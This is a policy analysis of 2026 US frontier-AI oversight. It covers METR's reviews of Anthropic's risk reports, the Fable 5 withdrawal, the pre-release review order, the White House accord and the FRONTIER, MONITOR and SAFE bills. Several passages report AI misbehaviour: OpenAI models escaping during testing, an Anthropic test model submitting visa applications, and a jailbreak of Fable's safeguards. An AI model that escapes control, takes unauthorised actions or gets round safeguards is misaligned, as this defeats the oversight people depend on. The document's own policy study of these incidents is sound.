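Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms agreed before the October announcement, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It removed nothing from the review, but it had withheld some examples from the public version of its own report. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

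In November METR published two more documents, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, and it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "roughly 2" would have been more informative without revealing any technical secret.

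Anthropic had a better reason for withholding most of the underlying evidence, which it said could help competitors. METR could still disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that its findings depended on the withheld evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than omitting the evidence silently, because readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

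### What to disclose about models in internal use

Public model cards contain little information about models that only a company's staff can use. For example, thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report covered an internal model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Mythos 5. California requires regular reports on the risks of internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither its law nor the EU's Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use.

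One proposal is a list of every model that does "privileged" work inside the company that developed it, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important infrastructure, even if the public can use the model too. Otherwise, a model would drop off the list when it went on sale, while it was still writing the code for its successor.

| Subject | What developers would disclose | Main risks of disclosure |
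|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Differences from public models, test scores, share of the company's internal computing used | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to speed up |
| Use | Types of task, how long agents work without direction, how much of their work people review | Reveals working methods; may attract criticism |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of misalignment tests | Helps attackers, or the models themselves, find weaknesses |
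| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, how staff report problems | Embarrassment; managers may avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

Developers would publish a general summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They would report after any significant change in how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. If a company won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four items: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how human experts review changes to its training systems and what proportion they review.

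The last item is a good example of information worth publishing, because a rival gains little from learning that people review 60% of changes rather than 90%, while the public learns a lot about how far the company trusts its models. But a list of attacks that the company's monitors fail to detect should stay confidential at least until the company has fixed the weaknesses.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because published safety frameworks leave a record that regulators can use later. This seems optimistic, because a record exposes a false statement only if someone eventually learns the truth. METR found gaps between Anthropic's public and private accounts only because it could read both. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify without access to the models, and they call for stronger outside oversight.

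Information about computing power is the hardest to handle. If a company suddenly moved most of its chips from serving customers to internal research, that could be an early sign that AI was about to improve much faster. Publishing the figure would warn everyone, but rivals might respond by moving their own chips to research. A confidential report to a regulator avoids this problem, but it is useful only if the regulator has the staff to understand it and the power to act.

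## Government review of models before release in the United States, April to September 2026

At the start of 2026, Congress had passed no law on holding back dangerous AI models, and President Trump had revoked the order that required developers to report on their models. By July his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public release of another. Officials said their review of new models was voluntary, but critics of different political leanings called it licensing.

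### Mythos and the draft order of May

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine.

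Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, so other companies' models were likely to acquire them too. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI had used a similar argument for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, but Anthropic had much better evidence of danger. The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux had already fixed the flaws it reported.

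Anthropic also discussed the model with American officials. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May some of these officials wanted the government to see new models before release, but without the power to block them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024.

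The White House then drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other partners. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours before. He had just spoken with his adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

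PPC Land (2026) reported that the draft already ruled out compulsory licensing. Some objections concerned the 90 days, which might delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Others concerned the leading role of the Treasury, which has little obvious expertise in testing AI.

### How section 3 of the order works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. Much of the order concerns the defence of government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, which Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called the most consequential part for AI developers, deals with new models. Under the text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has five steps:

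1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. They also set the score above which a model needs special attention.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and the head of CISA. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
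4. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though many news reports described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on the partner stage. If a company hands over a model to the government on 1 September and its partners then need a month to repair their software, the public might not get the model until November.

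Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licence, but the clause doesn't stop them from using another law.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while a small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped Anthropic search for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

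Three days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed an export licence before it could let any foreigner use either model, even a foreign employee working in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit code.

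If so, the Amazon technique gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone from it. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts.

Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. However, repeated attempts are easier to notice, and Anthropic expected the few answers that got through to lack the detail an attacker needs. The new classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than the old one.

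On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with its tests and computing power for joint research. It described these promises partly as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, but announced them on the day the government lifted the controls.

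### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to offer the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

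OpenAI started a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version had found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this kind of government review to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computers. The company accepted the limits as the quickest way to a wider release.

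CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official disputed that description, saying in a statement that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

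### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework for section 3 by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration was not going to broadcast things to everyone "just because things are unclassified" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

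Officials went through the document with invited companies on 4 August. People briefed on those meetings described some of its contents in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
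- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This makes the results more relevant to the public, because later training can change what a model does. But it also means a company may have used the model internally for months before anyone in government sees it.

The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Officials got Fable switched off three days after its release, but could not have done that with an open model. The administration could reasonably answer that closed American models were the most capable and therefore the most urgent to test. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the Daily Signal, that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models later.

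Secrecy may also have made the framework less effective. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter federal rules, objected to keeping the framework from the public. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the group wrote in a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026).

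### The request to hold models back from Britain

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies."

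The security argument has some merit. Giving a powerful model to more organisations creates more opportunities to steal or misuse it, and American agencies need time to repair any flaws the model finds in their systems. But delaying British tests also carries a safety risk. UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards in June, and a second team can find weaknesses that the first missed, especially if it has time to report them before launch.

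The administration reversed its decision in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute early access without angering the administration. Britain had nearly lost that access without a change in either country's law, because the arrangement depended only on the companies' willingness to cooperate.

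### Whether the review was licensing in practice

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, argued that it would create an involuntary licensing system. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

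In August, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It argues that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials decided what standards a model had to meet, who got it early and when the public could have it. In the center's view, the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing them imposed on its rival.

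The center also feared favouritism. It argued that secret rules could let an administration give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or delay one company's release while letting a competitor launch. These cases were hypothetical, but the government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity model with abilities similar to Mythos had met much less resistance on 22 June. The difference could reflect favouritism or officials improvising under pressure.

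Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also used the phrase "de facto licensing" and thought the result might be more burdensome than Biden's rules. So the description was not just a partisan attack, though people who accepted it could still disagree about whether licensing is a good idea.

The administration said that developers took part voluntarily and decided for themselves when to release a model. This is consistent with the text of the order but not with the letter to Anthropic, which required the company to obtain a licence. The requirement formally applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic could not separate them from Americans, so it needed the government's permission to offer the models to anyone.

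GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. OpenAI received a request, not a legal order, and it had been working with officials since before the action against Anthropic, so it might have agreed without that action. But a request from officials who have just taken a competitor's product off the market is hard to refuse. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, also reports some public pressure on companies to join. In June the White House called on Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google already did.

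Neither June case involved a company that released a powerful model against officials' wishes and suffered no consequences, which would be the best evidence for the administration's account.

### The legal basis for the export controls

The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters telling them they need a licence for a particular export. It has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the method familiar but its breadth in this case unprecedented, because the letter covered every foreign national in the world.

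Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two further changes. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered weights or source code. It also treated use through an API as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

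An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Another article in Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt at licensing that lacked a plausible legal basis. But a lawsuit can easily take longer than 18 days, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason to negotiate rather than sue.

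### Whether the cyber risk justified acting fast

Supporters of the intervention can point to how quickly an attacker could use a model like Mythos. A hospital may need weeks to install a software repair, while a criminal with the right model might find and exploit the flaw in a day. Congress cannot pass a law in that time. The company can switch off a hosted model later, but that will not recover stolen data or undo damage to a power grid. A delay of two or three weeks does little harm by comparison, though it also keeps the model from security teams.

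Some critics accepted part of this argument. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the department had a factual basis for finding a risk from foreign military intelligence, though they questioned the response. The Center for American Progress wrote that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

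The argument is strongest for the first few days, when officials had a worrying report and no time to check it. It justifies a short pause better than secrecy afterward. Once the government had examined the Amazon technique, it could have explained in general terms why the technique was dangerous or why it was lifting the controls. Other developers would then have known what to fix.

Officials could also have improvised less if they had prepared better. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in comments reported by PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts needed to assess them. CAISI did have experts, and the government had helped test Fable before its launch, but passing those tests gave Anthropic no assurance about what would happen three days later.

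### Criteria, risks and appeal compared with earlier rules

Under the American review, developers can learn unusually little about the rules and have unusually few formal ways to contest a decision.

| | Public criteria | Risks covered | Ways to contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Reporting above 10^26 operations of training compute | Included biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication | Officials had no power under the order to block a release |
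| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and published duties | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and others | A provider can dispute its classification and has at least 21 days to answer findings before a fine |
| US review in 2026 | None published | Cyber capabilities, in the classified benchmark | No appeal procedure in the order; a company can negotiate, or sue under other laws |

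**Criteria.** A benchmark measures danger more directly than training compute does, so NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers the order a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. But the government could still publish what kinds of ability it tests and roughly what level of ability is too high. The British government recommended in 2023 that people with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold, but outsiders don't have that information under the 2026 arrangement.

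Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published on 9 October, criticises the NSA's double role. Its director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. The federation, a research organisation that advises on science policy, made two proposals:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision.
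- NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

The research centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff. They depend on funding from the Defense Department rather than AI companies, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, which is part of that department and whose work they would check. Published partner criteria would be simpler to introduce and would ease the fear of favouritism, because a rural hospital or a small software firm could see whether it qualified and complain if officials passed it over.

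Anthropic has proposed public criteria for a different decision, how seriously to take a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for added ability, because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher for ease of use, since it mostly involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Officials might weigh these factors differently, but shared criteria would make it clear where they disagreed.

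**Range of risks.** The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, whereas nearly all earlier recommendations included biological weapons and many included loss of control. A model that could guide someone through making a biological virus might fall below the threshold if it were mediocre at hacking. CAISI can test for other dangers under its agreements with developers, and the framework's reference to "national security risks" may cover them too, but the order doesn't require testing for them. Starting with hacking is understandable because the danger was immediate and testers can check whether an attack on a program works. The order doesn't address incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed in July, when its models escaped during the company's own testing, and a review shortly before release comes too late to prevent them.

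**Appeal.** Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. Most executive orders contain similar wording, which does not prevent a company from suing under a statute. But a developer that disagrees with the NSA's designation has no set procedure for seeing the evidence or asking someone else to review it. The letter to Anthropic also gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to work out what to fix.

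The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In a case like Fable's, the company might still have had to switch its models off on the Friday evening. But it could have asked a judge to examine the government's reasons, and other developers could have read enough of those reasons to check their own models.

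## The White House accord and the bills in Congress, June to December 2026

Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. Trump had signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies in September, and his officials had just got the companies to agree to dates for carrying it out. In Congress, three proposals had replaced a June draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. The new proposals would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government stop a dangerous model.

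### Four layers of control

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The text is two pages long. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

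1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

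Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way. Finance staff keep the books, internal auditors and an outside accounting firm check them, and a board committee oversees the process. But the outside firm judges the books against published standards, and a regulator can punish it for approving false accounts. The AI companies have only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and no regulator supervises their auditors.

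The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because its controls start during training and so cover models that only a company's own staff use. In 2023, companies promised red-teaming and reports only for public releases. However, the auditors report to the company's board, so the public may never learn what they found.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal duties, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. A company that lies about what it has done may still face penalties under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can act against businesses that deceive consumers.

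### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

The task force began by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. It acted because a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

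At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

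Michael's job is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Such a system could fill the biggest gap in the earlier voluntary commitments, which barely covered incidents. Reporting an incident quickly may earn a company goodwill before its next release, but officials may instead respond with restrictions, as they did with Claude Fable 5 in June. Companies would find it easier to report if they knew in advance which incidents to report and how the government might respond.

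### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

The accord originally had no dates. The task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which Semafor reported first (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House published the list that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reproduces it.

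| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

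A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may start before they have standards to audit against, because the companies have until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors to set their minimum standards.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" can cover very different kinds of work. An accounting firm could check that a company ran the tests it listed, while a group like METR could try to break the company's monitoring. Anthropic already has six METR staff in its offices and might need to change little. A company with no such arrangement had four weeks to find an auditor. That is enough time to sign a contract, but hardly enough to agree on what the auditor may see and publish.

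### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

Binding proposals had been circulating in the House of Representatives since June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year.

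Independent verification organisations would have served as the auditors, monitoring risks continuously and reporting to CAISI. CAISI would have decided how much risk was acceptable, with help from security agencies, the White House science office and outside experts. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court. The Washington Examiner's supportive article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compared this system to an independent crash test rather than an audit of whether a company had kept its word.

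House Democrats, unions and consumer groups quickly opposed the 269-page draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for companies with more money. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers, with revenue and AI spending measured over the previous three years.

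| Developer | Main duties in the July version |
|---|---|
| Any developer above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly compliance audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
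| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

The compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier's judgment addresses the main weakness of California's SB 53, under which a company can comply with the law even if its framework is weak.

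The bill's definition of "good enough" is surprisingly permissive, though. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to society and has a 1% chance of causing 100,000 deaths. If a verifier values each life at $13 million, roughly the kind of figure American regulators use, the expected loss is $13 billion:

0.01 × 100,000 × $13 million = $13 billion

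The model passes on this reading, although few people would accept that risk. A verifier could weigh the harm differently, and the regulator could set stricter minimum requirements for frameworks, but the definition doesn't rule out this calculation.

The July version has stricter rules than SB 53 on reporting incidents. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack of Hugging Face. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that left a violation uncorrected for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

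Reactions to the FRONTIER Act were better than those to the June draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge called it "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after the bill was referred to committee on 23 July.

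Other members proposed narrower bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

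By September the Senate was working on its own framework. On 16 September a coalition that included ARI, Public Knowledge, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders about it (ARI, 2026). The groups wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal "floor" that states could exceed.

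### The three proposals of December

The next proposals were closer to what the coalition had requested. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan had also revised FRONTIER, this time without Obernolte's formal support, although the two were still talking.

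*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared the three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
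| Who tests or assesses | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Model must meet government safety standards |
| Who can block a model | In the July version, the commerce secretary, by temporary order | The government, by refusing approval | The commerce secretary |
| Internal use | In the July version, covered by risk reports and emergency orders | The approval requirement concerns release | Tests before internal deployment |
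| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation from the developer. The July version of FRONTIER relied on fines, which do not compensate victims.

The SAFE draft is the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow, or the resources it puts into developing them, and to keep "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than one on abilities, because officials can count chips. A legal limit on growth in abilities would lead to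 higher-stakes disputes like the one over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research.

SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Eighteen months before December 2026, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4, which was far less capable than Mythos 5. By contrast, FRONTIER's July version gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules.

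None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Whether auditors could do the work

Several of the proposals depend on experts and methods that are still scarce. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, objected to a federal plan because it relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors "that do not yet exist". The institute expected them to take several years to develop.

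Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation sees the lack of settled methods as a reason to use licensed verifiers. FRONTIER does not write detailed technical standards into law, so verifiers can change their tests as models and methods improve. This is a good argument against putting particular tests in a statute, but flexible rules don't help when verifiers have no reliable test, as is the case for hidden goals.

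Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether it gave testers the version it later sold, since these checks depend more on access than on new science. For harder judgements, the law needs to specify what happens when a verifier cannot reach a conclusion. FRONTIER's July version requires a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but it places no such duty on a verifier that finds the evidence inadequate, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

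Verifiers' independence is also a problem, because a developer that chooses its own verifier can avoid strict ones. FRONTIER would reduce this risk by having the government license verifiers, penalising false statements in their reports, and having Congress's audit agency review their independence every year. But verifiers would still have only a few very large customers, each with a lot of influence over them. The government evaluators in the SAFE draft would not depend on developers for their income, but the government would have to compete with those developers to hire them.

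### The power to stop a model

In the summer, critics of de facto licensing feared secret criteria, favouritism and delay. MONITOR would make approval compulsory, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the administration already does. That would be an improvement for developers if the law also gave them clear criteria and a way to appeal, but a slow regulator could still keep useful models from hospitals and security teams. A law that requires approval only before public release would also miss models that companies keep for their own use, and could encourage companies to keep their most dangerous models in-house.

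Under FRONTIER's narrower July version, the commerce secretary can restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and normally only after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. Each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

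These rules would have helped Anthropic in June, though they might not have kept Claude Fable 5 online, because the controls lasted 18 days and the limit is 45. Anthropic would have known the reasons for the controls and what it had to fix, and Commerce would have had to explain how a technique that also worked on weaker models created an imminent catastrophe. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on such grounds, though they could try to get around this by giving a different reason, such as preventing foreign access.

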